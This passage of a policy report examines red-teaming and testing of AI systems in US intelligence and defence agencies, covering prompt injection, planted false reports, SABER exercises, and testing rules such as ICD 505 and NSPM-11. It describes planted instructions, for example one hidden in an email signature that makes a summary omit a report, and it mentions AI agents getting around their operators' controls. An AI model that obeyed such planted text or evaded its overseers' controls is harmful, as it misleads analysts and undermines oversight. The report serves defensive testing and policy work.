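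One experiment could measure both ordinary omissions and those caused by an attack. Suppose an agency assembles 100 sets of documents, each with one report that two experienced analysts agree the summary must mention. It runs the assistant on each set twice, once with the documents unaltered and once with a planted instruction to ignore that report. If the summaries mention the report 92 times without the instruction and 71 times with it, ordinary error accounts for eight omissions and the attack for about 21 more, with a margin of error of roughly ten. The red team should first be free to revise the instruction on other sets of documents, because otherwise the experiment would not test an attacker who adapts.

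### False reports without instructions

An opponent can publish a false story and wait for the assistant to repeat it. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents does not protect against this, and neither does a filter that looks for such instructions, because the story contains none. The contests described above would not count the result as an attack.

Propaganda has always worked this way on human analysts, but an assistant can make it more effective by removing the clues they use to detect it. If 40 websites copy the same false report, an analyst who opens a few of them may notice the identical phrasing. An assistant's summary might mention only that 40 outlets have reported the event. Open-source text can also enter a model through its training data, as with the poisoned examples in TrojAI, in which case claims drawn from that text appear without a source.

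Estimates of how often an assistant repeats a planted story depend heavily on the questions testers ask. Suppose it does so in 30 per cent of answers to questions about that story, and such stories come up in 5 per cent of the questions analysts ask. Testers who ask only about planted stories will measure a rate of 30 per cent, while those who use analysts' ordinary questions will measure 1.5 per cent for the same assistant. The first figure is more relevant to an analyst who follows the opponent's propaganda, and the second to the agency as a whole.

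Obscure subjects need separate testing. When thousands of articles describe an event, a few dozen planted false ones may have little effect on what an assistant retrieves. For a dispute in a small border town, the planted articles may be almost the only ones, and intelligence analysts ask about such places more often than the public does. A test of only well-known falsehoods, which fact-checkers have already rebutted many times, would probably make the assistant look safer than it is.

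An agency could measure how repetition affects an assistant's answers by using invented claims, which it knows to be false. Its testers could write a false report about a minor official, add one, five or 25 reworded copies to a closed collection of articles, and ask the assistant about him. They would record whether each answer presented the claim as fact, attributed it to its source or pointed out that the copies had a common origin. If the share of answers presenting it as fact rose with the number of copies, the assistant would be treating repetition as confirmation.

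## Standing red teams in the US defence and intelligence agencies

Language-model assistants change every few months, and so do the attacks on them. An agency that tests an assistant only once will soon have a result for a system it no longer uses. Continuous testing requires a permanent group, called a standing red team, that attacks each new version, and a routine for handling its findings. US agencies publish little about their own routines, but several government programmes show what such teams and routines look like.

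### From an attack to a permanent test

The red team begins with a threat model. For an assistant that summarises intercepted email, the assumed opponent might be a foreign ministry that can write anything in its own messages, never sees the summaries and wants them to omit a missile test. The red team attacks within those limits. If it hides an instruction in an email signature and the assistant follows it in six out of 20 runs, the team should record that rate as well as the instruction's wording, because a language model can respond differently to the same input.

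During triage, staff repeat the attack, merge duplicates and decide which faults to repair first. Ten messages that all exploit signatures may represent a single fault, which the developers might repair by deleting signatures before the assistant processes the text. Majumdar and colleagues advise checking that a repair has not introduced a new problem. Deleting signatures might introduce one, because they often give the sender's rank. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming without such follow-up is only performative.

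The team then saves the attack, a few rewordings of it and some harmless emails with signatures, and runs them all on every later version, which programmers call regression testing. A regression test for Portuguese dates would have helped EMBERS in 2015.

Testers will still miss some faults, so somebody has to monitor the system in use. The National Academies recommend software that monitors a model for falling performance, and suggest checking that software by making a model fail on purpose. Some failures are much easier to monitor than others. Software can detect that a recogniser has stopped finding tanks at a known tank depot, but it would usually miss that a summary had left something out.

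### Eight hundred potential findings

In January 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced that it had completed a crowdsourced red-teaming pilot on military medicine. More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025). They used three well-known language models to summarise clinical notes and give medical advice about fictional patients. Organisers from the non-profit Humane Intelligence concealed which model was which. Participants produced over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases, some related to demographics, but officials did not describe them further.

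MeriTalk's *CDAO Identifies More Than 800 Medical AI Vulnerabilities* leaves out the word "potential", which makes the result sound more certain than it was. The 200 participants averaged about four findings each, and some probably found the same fault. If a quarter of the 800 findings were duplicates and testers could reproduce only half of the rest, 300 faults would remain. The CDAO also did not publish the number of attempts or a breakdown by model, so readers cannot use the count to calculate a failure rate or choose between the three models.

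Much of the method would transfer to intelligence work. Summarising a patient's notes is similar to summarising an agency's reports on one person, because both involve a long file with conflicting entries in which an omission can do harm. An analyst who follows a country's army will notice a wrong regiment, just as a nurse will notice a wrong dose that an engineer would miss. Fictional cases also let people without access to real files take part. The findings transfer less well, and so does the threat model, because an adversary may plant instructions in the material an agency collects, which patients rarely do in their records.

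According to the CDAO's announcement, reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, the exercise would produce benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors and tools. The datasets would work as permanent tests, provided the vendors could not train on them. The office was also writing a playbook so that other parts of the Defense Department could run similar exercises.

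### Attacking the vehicle as well as the model

SABER, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aims to build a red team for battlefield AI that can serve as an example for others. Researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in controlled settings, with full access to the model and full control of its inputs. The programme's solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), warns that such results may be misleading about how well the attacks would work in military use.

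SABER therefore plans two nine-month exercises against working machines in realistic conditions. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make small helicopter drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance. The team can place deceptive objects, interfere with sensors or hack into the data used for retraining. It receives no passwords or model weights in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the agency will vary how much the team knows, to measure how much access matters.

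Each exercise includes four experiments, at the end of months one, three, six and nine. In the first, the team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline. The programme's manager, Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, defines the team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its normal average speed. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the three weights θ add to 1. R is higher when an attack is more damaging, or faster or cheaper to produce. The targets for the later experiments are 10, 20 and 40 per cent above the baseline.

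The team could reach the last target without doing any more damage. Suppose the weights are equal, and the first attack cuts the vehicle's speed by a fifth at the maximum time and cost. The denominator is then (0.8 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.93. If the team later produces the same attack at 60 per cent of the time and cost, the denominator falls to (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3, or 0.67. R rises by 40 per cent, but the vehicle is no slower. Cheaper attacks matter because more opponents can afford them, but an officer deciding whether to deploy the vehicle would learn more from the three separate numbers than from R.

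For the drones, Bastian's slides give the mission failure rate as the measure under attack and the success rate as the normal measure. Dividing the failure rate by the success rate in the formula would make R fall as the attacks improved, so the team presumably has to use the success rate for both.

No results from SABER appear to be public. DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a four-month planning stage before the first exercise. If planning began in February, that exercise would run from June 2026 to about February 2027.

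SABER mainly covers AI that interprets sensor data, not AI that writes text, so its results will be more relevant to Maven's image recognition than to the AI assistants that analysts use. The solicitation includes an attack in which an intruder alters the stored training data so that the model does worse in one particular environment but still performs well on test ranges. This would be a serious problem for any agency that retrains its own models.

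### When to test again

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* notes that there is no consensus on how often to re-evaluate models in use. A fixed schedule is simple to enforce, but a system can change the day after a test. It makes more sense to retest after particular events and keep scheduled tests as a backup.

| Event | Why an old result may no longer hold | What to run first |
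|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Any behaviour may have changed | All permanent tests, then a new red-team exercise |
| New instructions, filter or tool | The change may undo a repair or give attackers another way in | Saved attacks on that part, plus ordinary tasks |
| New data source or sensor software | The inputs differ from those in the test | A labelled sample of the new data |
| New region, mission or group of users | The cases and the likely opponents differ | A review of the threat model |
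| New attack method or better attacking model | Opponents can do more than the red team could | New attacks designed for this system |
| Incident or unexplained fall in performance | A fault got past the earlier tests | An attempt to reproduce the failure |

Running these tests by hand would be slow. In January 2026 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) asked companies about tools for AI test, evaluation, verification and validation. According to Intelligence Community News' *DIA releases AI TEVV RFI* (2026), it wanted measures that senior leaders could also use to judge how far to trust a system. DefenseScoop's *Defense Intelligence Agency seeks AI validation tools* reports that the agency was especially interested in automating continuous testing during development, deployment and use. This request for information does not commit DIA to buy anything or show how much testing it already did.

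DIA also said that its systems may operate at several levels of classification, which complicates the cycle. If an assistant fails on a top-secret document, the test team may not be allowed to send that document to developers who work on an unclassified network. Someone has to rewrite the document with invented facts and confirm that the assistant still fails on the new version, or the developers may repair a different fault.

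The number of systems also makes testing difficult. A Pentagon tool that lets staff build their own AI agents had produced 100,000 agent tools by April 2026, according to AFCEA's *Promoting Faith in AI for National Security*. The CDAO's test team was working on how to evaluate the ways people use them. Testing each one for an hour would take 100,000 hours, or about a year's work for 50 people. Testers will have to start with the agents that could do the most harm and rely on automated checks for most of the others.

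Results can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 Israel Soong, deputy director of the CIA's Office of AI, said the agency could in some cases give users a new model within seven to ten days of its release, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Enters Scale Phase of AI Adoption*. MeriTalk does not report what testing the CIA does during that period.

Suppose a company releases a new version every 90 days, the agency gives it to analysts on day 10, and a full red-team exercise finishes on day 60. The next version replaces it on day 100. Analysts then use each version for 50 days before the exercise finishes and 40 days afterwards.

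Permanent tests can fill part of this gap. Software could probably run 400 saved attacks ten times each, or 4,000 runs in total, well within the ten days. These runs would show whether old faults had returned but would not find new ones, so the agency could limit the new model to routine work until the red team had finished.

### Reading a falling count

An agency that tests continuously will have a count of new faults for each quarter. That count can fall just because the red team did less work, as in the invented figures below, but officials will naturally take the fall as a sign of progress.

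| Quarter | Attempts | New kinds of failure | New kinds per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,000 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Second | 1,000 | 22 | 2.2 |
| Third | 500 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Fourth | 200 | 5 | 2.5 |

Even the last column needs care, because a team tends to find the easiest faults first. A count can also fall because the team keeps trying tricks that developers have already blocked, or because triage staff have begun to merge more findings. A fall is better evidence of improvement if the amount of work, the team's skill and the counting rules have all stayed the same. Severity also matters, since one attack that removes warnings from summaries may be worse than 40 that produce odd formatting.

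A different calculation estimates how much a team has left to find. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it from their wartime codebreaking. Suppose a red team has made 500 attempts, and 40 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / attempts = 40/500 = 8 per cent

This works because 40 of the 500 attempts each produced a kind of failure that none of the other 499 did, so an attempt picked at random has an 8 per cent chance of being one of them. Attempt 501 is in almost the same position, so its chance of revealing a new kind of failure is also about 8 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly three percentage points either way. The team should expect about eight new kinds in the next 100 attempts, or slightly fewer as fewer remain to be found.

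The estimate depends on how staff sort the failures. If they put those 40 into ten broader groups of four, no group contains only one failure, and the estimate drops to zero even though the system has not changed. The team should settle its categories before testing starts.

The estimate also assumes that the testers and methods stay the same. This assumption suits a large crowd, or a program that generates attacks at fixed settings, better than a team whose attempts build on one another. A new adversary breaks it completely. Suppose the team continues to 2,500 attempts and ten kinds of failure have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 0.4 per cent. Then a linguist joins, writes instructions in Pashto and finds six new kinds in 50 attempts, a rate of 12 per cent. The 0.4 per cent was a good forecast of what the old team would find, but it did not measure what people with other skills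 could find. The 3/n bound has the same weakness when opponents choose the inputs.

### Narrow tests and narrow repairs

Majumdar and colleagues' main criticism is that AI red-teaming has become a search for flaws in models. They argue that it should challenge the assumptions behind a whole project, starting before anyone builds the tool. The team would first ask whether the job needs AI, then examine the data, the design and how people use the system, continuing until the agency retires it.

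The school strike at Minab supports their argument. A red team that spent a year trying to fool Maven's recognition models would not have discovered that an analyst's note could not reach the target database. Bastian similarly told SIGNAL Media that work on the risks has been "overly focused on the model". SABER also covers sensors, data links and retraining, but its two main measures, a vehicle's speed and a drone's success rate, would not show whether officers trust a tool too much.

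In bug-hunting, a team can repeat a saved attack the same night, and two testers will usually agree on whether it worked. A finding that officers rely too heavily on a tool is harder to score and much harder to turn into a permanent test. An agency needs both kinds of work, but bug-hunting produces more numbers for a progress report and may therefore attract more of the funding.

Another criticism is that developers defend only against attacks they have seen. The adaptive attacks described in the previous section are good reason to worry about this.

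Hidden tests can measure how much a repair depends on the developers having seen the attacks. Suppose the red team writes 20 versions of the email-signature attack, gives ten to the developers and keeps the rest. Before the repair, both sets succeed 30 per cent of the time. Afterwards, the known versions succeed 1 per cent of the time and the hidden ones 22 per cent. The developers have mostly taught the assistant to recognise the ten texts they were given. The team will need new hidden versions for the next repair.

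NIST, which ran the TrojAI contest, is building a public service that tests AI models on data withheld from their developers. Its road map, NIST (2026), describes a testbed in which outside organisations supply the data and developers submit models for NIST to run on it. The testbed launched in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tests. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the subjects as controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), checking variants in the human genome and recognising public safety events in images. The image test is the closest to intelligence work and has 3,000 trials.

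Participation is voluntary, and NIST posts the results publicly. NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. The road map aims for enough security to handle controlled but unclassified data, so an intelligence agency would have to build its own version for secret material. A hidden test is still fixed, so it cannot replace an adaptive attacker.

Rotating the red team brings in people who have not learned the existing team's habits. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that in-house teams may lack diversity, know too much about the system, and favour the developer's idea of harm over the users'. They describe a 2024 public exercise, part of a NIST pilot, that enrolled 457 people from across the United States. Participants attacked assistants for meal planning, travel, and films and television. An agency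 could run a similar public exercise on the commercial model underlying its assistant, but only people with security clearances could attack the classified version.

Two teams can also help estimate how many faults remain. Suppose one finds 30 faults and the other, working separately, finds 24, including 12 of the first team's. The second team has therefore found 40 per cent of the first team's faults. If it also found 40 per cent of all faults, the total is 24/0.4, or 60. Together the teams have found 42, which leaves about 18. If both tend to find the same easy faults, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The teams should therefore have different training and methods, and should not share notes until they finish.

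Live exercises come closest to the broad red-teaming that Majumdar and colleagues want, because they test the staff as well as the software. With a senior official's approval, a red team could slip a prepared email into the material an office collects and see whether the resulting false summary reaches a finished report. A small group would need to know about the exercise and be ready to stop it before the report went to a policymaker.

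AI agents add another risk because they might do something the red team had not planned. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued guidance on incidents during training and evaluation in which AI agents get around their operators' controls without being told to. According to ExecutiveGov, the guidance has ten voluntary practices, including stopping the unwanted behaviour and making sure the agents are under control before they resume work.

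These exercises take a lot of effort, so an office might manage only one a month. If three of the year's 12 planted emails distorted a finished report, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 57 per cent, which is too wide a range for comparing one year with the next. But the team could trace whether each failure occurred because the assistant omitted the facts, the analyst did not open the source, or a reviewer saw the mistake and had no way to report it.

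## United States rules on testing, and who counts as independent

No published American rule appears to require an intelligence agency to run live exercises like these. Congress has told the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies, to write guidelines for evaluating AI models. The resulting directive leaves most testing decisions to the agency that uses the system. In June 2026 President Trump rescinded the memorandum that supplied the directive's minimum standards.

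### What Congress required

The main law is section 3334m of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in 2022 and expanded in December 2023. The expansion gave the Director of National Intelligence one year to set minimum guidelines for evaluating the performance of models that intelligence agencies build or buy. The guidelines might specify when to monitor a model continuously, and when falling performance should lead an agency to retrain or retire it. They might also require performance objectives in suppliers' contracts, explain how auditors should examine a model, and specify when testers should look for weaknesses that an attacker could use to disable a system, corrupt it or extract private data.

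The listed items are only examples, because the words "such as by" introduce them. A DNI could probably comply by issuing guidelines that never mention deliberate attacks. Even guidelines that covered every item would only have to state the conditions under which testing is required. It might be enough to require adversarial testing only for software that can launch a missile, which would exempt an assistant that summarises intercepted email.

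Congress added a firmer duty in a December 2025 amendment, which ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* reproduces in an unofficial copy. The intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another officer picked by the Director of National Intelligence, must set standards for testing models "in proportion to risk". These must include benchmarks and methods for common uses such as machine translation and object recognition. The chief AI officer must also set standards for secure computers on which agencies can test models before buying them. An agency without such computers may have to judge a supplier's object-recognition model on public images.

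Testing in proportion to risk makes sense when there are far more tools than testers. But someone has to judge the risk before seeing any test results, and can get it wrong. For example, a program that sorts incoming reports by topic may look harmless, but it could file a warning of an attack under the wrong topic, where the analysts who need it might not see it.

The amendment sets no deadline for either task. Avril Haines, the DNI under President Biden, appointed a chief AI officer, but as of July 2026 it was unclear whether anyone still held the post, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). If the post is vacant, the DNI can assign the testing standards to someone else, but the law names no one else to do the work on test computers.

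### Each agency as its own examiner

Haines set out detailed policy in Intelligence Community Directive 505, which she signed on 17 January 2025, 26 days after the statutory deadline and three days before the Biden administration ended. The DNI's office (ODNI) later reissued the directive with minor amendments as *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The directive requires each agency to test its AI for unexpected changes in performance, either continuously or at intervals the agency chooses ("at a periodicity determined by the IC element").

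The interval between tests can greatly affect how many errors reach analysts. Suppose an assistant writes 200 summaries a day, and an update raises the share with a serious error from 2 to 10 per cent, which adds 16 faulty summaries a day. If the agency tests once a year and the update could come at any time, the fault will last about six months on average before a test reveals it, and analysts will have received about 2,900 extra faulty summaries. With monthly tests, they would receive about 240. Either schedule could comply with the directive, as long as the agency considers it enough to maintain the performance it needs.

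Each agency must also periodically audit its own AI. The directive requires only that the agency's staff be able to review and verify the results. It does not require the auditors to be separate from the people who built or bought the system.

An agency can also waive the minimum practices for managing AI risk. It must report each waiver to the intelligence community's chief AI officer within three days of issuing it, and the chief AI officer forwards the report to ODNI's civil liberties officer. The agency doesn't need approval from either official, and the directive doesn't give either one the power to cancel a waiver. Reporting still has some value because an official who receives 40 waivers from one agency and two from another can ask why. But the agency may already be using the system when the report arrives.

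The directive lets staff use "malicious techniques" against their agency's own AI only if the agency's chief AI officer has approved this in advance for an authorised purpose such as testing. This is a reasonable precaution, since a security team that noticed an attack would otherwise struggle to tell a tester from a spy. But it also creates a conflict of interest, because the red team needs permission from the official who coordinates the agency's adoption of AI. An agency could reduce this conflict by approving a year of attacks at once, within agreed limits, so that the red team would not need new permission to attack a tool the official favours.

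There are good arguments for leaving so much to the agencies. They have the secret data and know what each tool is for, and a single testing interval would not suit both a translation program and a missile warning system. The directive also includes some useful protections. Agencies must tell users how to report poor performance and let them reject what the AI recommends. An agency must also give at least 30 days' notice of a planned change to its AI that could seriously harm another agency's work. That notice period could conflict with the CIA's aim of sometimes giving users a new model within seven to ten days of its release.

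### The missing minimum practices

Directive 505 took its minimum practices from a framework for managing the risks of AI in national security, which Biden issued on 24 October 2024 together with National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on AI. The framework restricted some uses of AI and set minimum practices for others. The directive told the intelligence community's chief AI officer to write a risk-management framework for the agencies that included at least those restrictions and practices.

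On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. That guidance presumably includes the 2024 framework. It is less clear whether it includes Directive 505, which NSPM-11 does not name. Directive 505 also rests on the statute, and NSPM-11 orders agency heads to update their policies, which suggests that existing policies remain in force until they do.

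If the directive survives, it requires agencies to follow minimum practices from a framework that no longer applies. If the chief AI officer had copied those practices into a framework for the intelligence agencies by June, the copy may still bind them. Otherwise, the duty to report waivers has little meaning, because the agencies have no minimum practices to waive.

The gap may be widest for free chatbots. The directive's rules on audits and periodic testing do not cover AI that is freely available to the public if an agency uses it unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. Only the paragraph on the risk-management framework applies to such tools, and that paragraph relied on NSM-25.

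It is unclear whether ODNI has revised the directive since NSPM-11. About three months before Trump signed the memorandum, Defense One reported in *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) that ODNI was working on a policy framework and standards to speed up the adoption of AI and other technology.

### Reliability and robustness in NSPM-11

NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions".

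These definitions call for different tests. If a contract specifies a tank recogniser for clear daylight pictures, and the recogniser gets 300 out of 300 such pictures right, that is good evidence of reliability but not of robustness, because every picture came from inside the intended conditions.

To measure robustness, testers have to test the system in conditions its specification doesn't cover, for example on pictures taken in snow or at dusk, and report the results for each condition separately. NSPM-11 doesn't set a level of performance that a system must maintain, so a supplier could argue that finding 30 per cent of tanks in snow is enough.

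Testers cannot show that a system is robust in the full sense of the definition, because no list of conditions can cover everything outside those the system was intended for. They can show how it performed in specified conditions, and an honest certifier would list those conditions on the certificate.

The memorandum's testing requirement is also narrower than its list of desired qualities. It calls for "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, to assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability, but not robustness. The better engineering view is that agencies can't ensure a robust design without testing it, but an agency short of time could read the text to mean that a supplier's account of the design is enough.

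The term "red-team" appears only once in NSPM-11, in a passage on helping companies protect their technology. The government is to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies", which may include joint red-team exercises. The passage mainly addresses theft, including distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The memorandum does not require any agency to red-team its own tools, although its test methods, due in October 2026, could add such a requirement.

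### The deadlines of September and October 2026

NSPM-11 leaves most of the detail to later documents. The table gives the ones most relevant to testing, with dates calculated from the signing.

| Document | Due | What NSPM-11 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | 3 September | Officials must issue it, with reporting requirements |
| Plan for computing resources, including an AI test range | 3 September | Officials must develop the plan; the range depends on funding |
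| Faster process for buying the newest models | 3 October | Agencies must update their procurement |
| Strategy for AI risk management and assurance | 3 October | Officials must submit it for White House review |
| Standard test methods (TEVV) | 3 October | Officials must submit them for White House review |

None of these seems to have been public by early October 2026, but this does not show that the officials missed the deadlines. The test methods, for example, go to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director for review and are published only "where appropriate", so they may have been delivered on time and kept secret. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an opponent who knew exactly which attacks the agencies test for could choose others. Publishing general rules, such as a minimum sample size or a requirement to use separate testers, would reveal much less.

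Agencies had to finish their faster buying process on the same day that the test methods went for review. Unless they saw drafts, they had to design the process without knowing the final methods. They may have to change it later.

The policy due in September comes from the Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The committee deals mainly with cybersecurity, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets out its structure and the NSA director's role in protecting these systems. Its members should know a lot about stolen passwords and altered software, but they may know less about whether an AI assistant's summary is right. A system can keep its data secret, resist tampering and run without failures, and still give the wrong location for a regiment.

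OMB's part may correct for this. NSPM-11 calls for consistency, to the extent appropriate, with the rules for other government AI, including OMB's memorandum M-25-21, which requires civilian agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards. If the new policy copies those requirements, it will restore some of the minimum practices that the intelligence agencies may have lost in June.

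The test range could fill a gap left by written rules. NSPM-11 places it in a plan for computing facilities, so it may be a set of secure computers on which agencies can compare models. That would help them test language-model assistants, but to test image recognition they would also need real vehicles, camouflage nets and bad weather, as in DARPA's SABER exercises.

### Speed and assurance

The White House says NSPM-11 will give soldiers and intelligence staff the most advanced and reliable AI "while ensuring their responsible use" (quoted in Gokmen, 2026, *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise*). The memorandum's text supports part of this claim. For example, agencies must ensure that no company can materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps testers, because an unannounced update could make their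 results out of date.

Critics focus on what the memorandum removed. The American privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

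The critics are right about the order of events on testing. The memorandum rescinded NSM-25 the day Trump signed the new document, but the replacement policy was not due for another 90 days. The memorandum also directs agencies to make the newest models widely available "without delay". During those months, agencies were clearly instructed to move fast but had only a general instruction to test.

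Supporters can answer that delay has a cost too, because analysts go on using a worse tool while testers examine a better one. Whether speed pays depends on how often new models have serious faults. Suppose the old assistant makes a serious error in 20 summaries a day. A good new model would make ten, and a faulty one 60. If the chance that the new model is faulty is q, the expected number of errors after an immediate switch is

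10 × (1 − q) + 60 × q = 10 + 50q

This equals 20 when q is 0.2, so switching at once produces fewer errors on average only if fewer than one new model in five is faulty. An agency can estimate q only by testing new models and recording the results. It can do better than either choice by first giving the new model to a tenth of its analysts, which limits the damage if the model is faulty.

The calculation treats all errors as equal and assumes that nobody exploits them. An opponent who finds a fault in a new model can wait to exploit it until it is most useful, so the case for switching to the new model immediately is weaker for assistants that process hostile text.

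Outsiders can do little to enforce the memorandum because, like most such documents, it creates no right that anyone could use against the government in court. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, two experts also discuss what Congress should do next.

### The 2027 intelligence bills

Congress passes a bill each year to authorise intelligence spending. The U.S. Senate's version for 2027, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would add several rules on testing. It was still a bill on 5 August 2026, the date of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

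The most useful provision may be a modest reporting requirement. Every 180 days, the DNI would tell the congressional intelligence committees about new kinds of AI that any agency was considering using within a year. Each report would list the tests the agencies had done, the tests still needed, and whether they had the money and staff to do them. Requiring agencies to list the missing tests would make it harder for them to report only their successful ones, and the committees would see the list before an agency started using the tool. The reports would be classified, so outsiders could not check them.

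The chief AI officer would also have to review each agency's test methods and benchmarks and make sure they keep up with the systems' abilities. Someone outside the agency would then regularly see how it tests, though not necessarily the results. The committee's summary of the bill omits this duty.

The bill would also require the DNI to review every process in which intelligence agencies use AI to help choose targets for lethal strikes. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the community's joint assessments, would study how advanced models could cause errors. The DNI would report whether users learn about a tool's limits, including the cutoff date of its training data and the databases it cannot reach.

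This last requirement is relevant to the strike on the school in Minab, where staff reportedly expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence. A notice that the software did not check the age of database entries might have corrected that expectation. But the officers had bypassed alerts about old intelligence, so a notice alone might not have changed what they did.

The bill's closest provision to red-teaming is a research project for IARPA. The agency would run demonstrations with advanced AI models, in isolated computer systems, to find weaknesses that appear when an adversary's AI interacts directly with the intelligence community's. IARPA would have to start within 90 days of the law's passage and brief Congress within 180 days, so it might have only three months of results to report. This would be a single project rather than a standing team, although IARPA would have to list the weaknesses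 that need further work.

The bill would require the DNI to consider rules for logging AI agents' actions, reversing unauthorised ones and monitoring the agents continuously. It would also create a process for tracking incidents in which someone compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. That definition covers a planted instruction that corrupts a summary, but probably not an unintentional error such as the missing Portuguese dates in EMBERS. A record of unintentional errors would be at least as useful to testers, because it would show them which conditions to try next.

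Some of the Senate's changes could weaken existing rules by accident. The bill would abolish the post of chief data officer for the intelligence community, but Directive 505 makes that officer responsible for setting standards for documenting training data. Testers need this documentation to find out, for example, whether a recogniser's training images included snow. The DNI could give this responsibility to someone else, but that would not happen automatically.

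The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own version on 20 July. According to Federal News Network, that version would write the chief AI officer's post into law and "significantly" increase funding for access to advanced models, though the public text does not include a figure. A legal duty to fill the post would help, because many of the testing rules depend on whoever holds it.

### Who would do the testing

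Most of these rules leave testing with the agencies. The NSA's role is especially mixed because its director helps write the standard test methods for the national security community under NSPM-11, while the agency also builds and uses AI, as SKYNET showed. The NSA is one of the few bodies with the technical skill for the job, but it would be in the same position as NGA, whose accreditation pilot examines image models of the kind NGA itself supplies. A simple safeguard would be to have another agency apply the methods to the NSA's own tools.

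Outside testers usually need a company's consent to test its models. NSPM-11 offers partnerships only to willing companies, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tests models by agreement with the companies. The Senate bill would have the NSA's AI Security Center open a test facility to academic and private researchers at a subsidised price, but they could test a company's private model there only if the company agreed.

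Test results can be unrepresentative when companies choose whether to give access to their models. Suppose ten companies sell assistants. Six have models that follow planted instructions 2 per cent of the time, and four have models that do so 12 per cent of the time. If only the first six volunteer, the tested average is 2 per cent, but the average for all ten is 6 per cent. An agency can avoid this problem for the models it uses, because it can refuse to buy one that it hasn't tested. The government has less influence over a company that doesn't need its business.

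The proposed facility would at least let researchers publish, since the bill allows limits only where they are necessary to protect classified information or a company's proprietary information. A company could try to use the second exception to withhold its model's failure rate by claiming that the rate is proprietary. A written rule that failure rates can always be published, even when the attacks behind them cannot, would prevent this.

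Expertise is also scarce. NSPM-11 calls for an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside specialists who could help the government when needed. Some of them could test systems that permanent staff had built or bought. But many of the best candidates work for the companies that sell the models, and a legal commentary on Mondaq raises the possibility that taking part could become an expectation of doing business with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Reserve members should at least not test products made by their own employers or their employers' competitors.

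The intelligence community also has an inspector general, Christopher Fox, who investigates misconduct and waste. The House bill would give his office the same law enforcement powers as the inspectors general of cabinet departments. Fox argues that the lack of these powers has held back oversight. The powers could help him preserve evidence if an agency hid a bad test result, but they would not help him measure a recogniser's recall, which would require data scientists and labelled pictures.

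The table compares the main candidates. The entries on expertise are rough judgments.

| Who tests or checks | Access | Expertise | Power to publish | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's own test staff | Full | High, including knowledge of the task | Only with the agency's consent | Only if the agency's leaders support them |
| Intelligence community's chief AI officer | Waivers, model registry and reports from agencies | Depends on the staff | Only through the DNI | Can add minimum practices but not cancel a waiver |
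| Inspector general | Wide | Strong on audits, less so on models | Some unclassified reports | None; recommends changes |
| Researchers at the proposed NSA facility | Models whose makers agree | High, but little knowledge of secret tasks | Yes, except for secret or proprietary information | None |
| Congressional intelligence committees | Mainly what agencies report | Limited | Limited by secrecy | Can withhold money or change the law |

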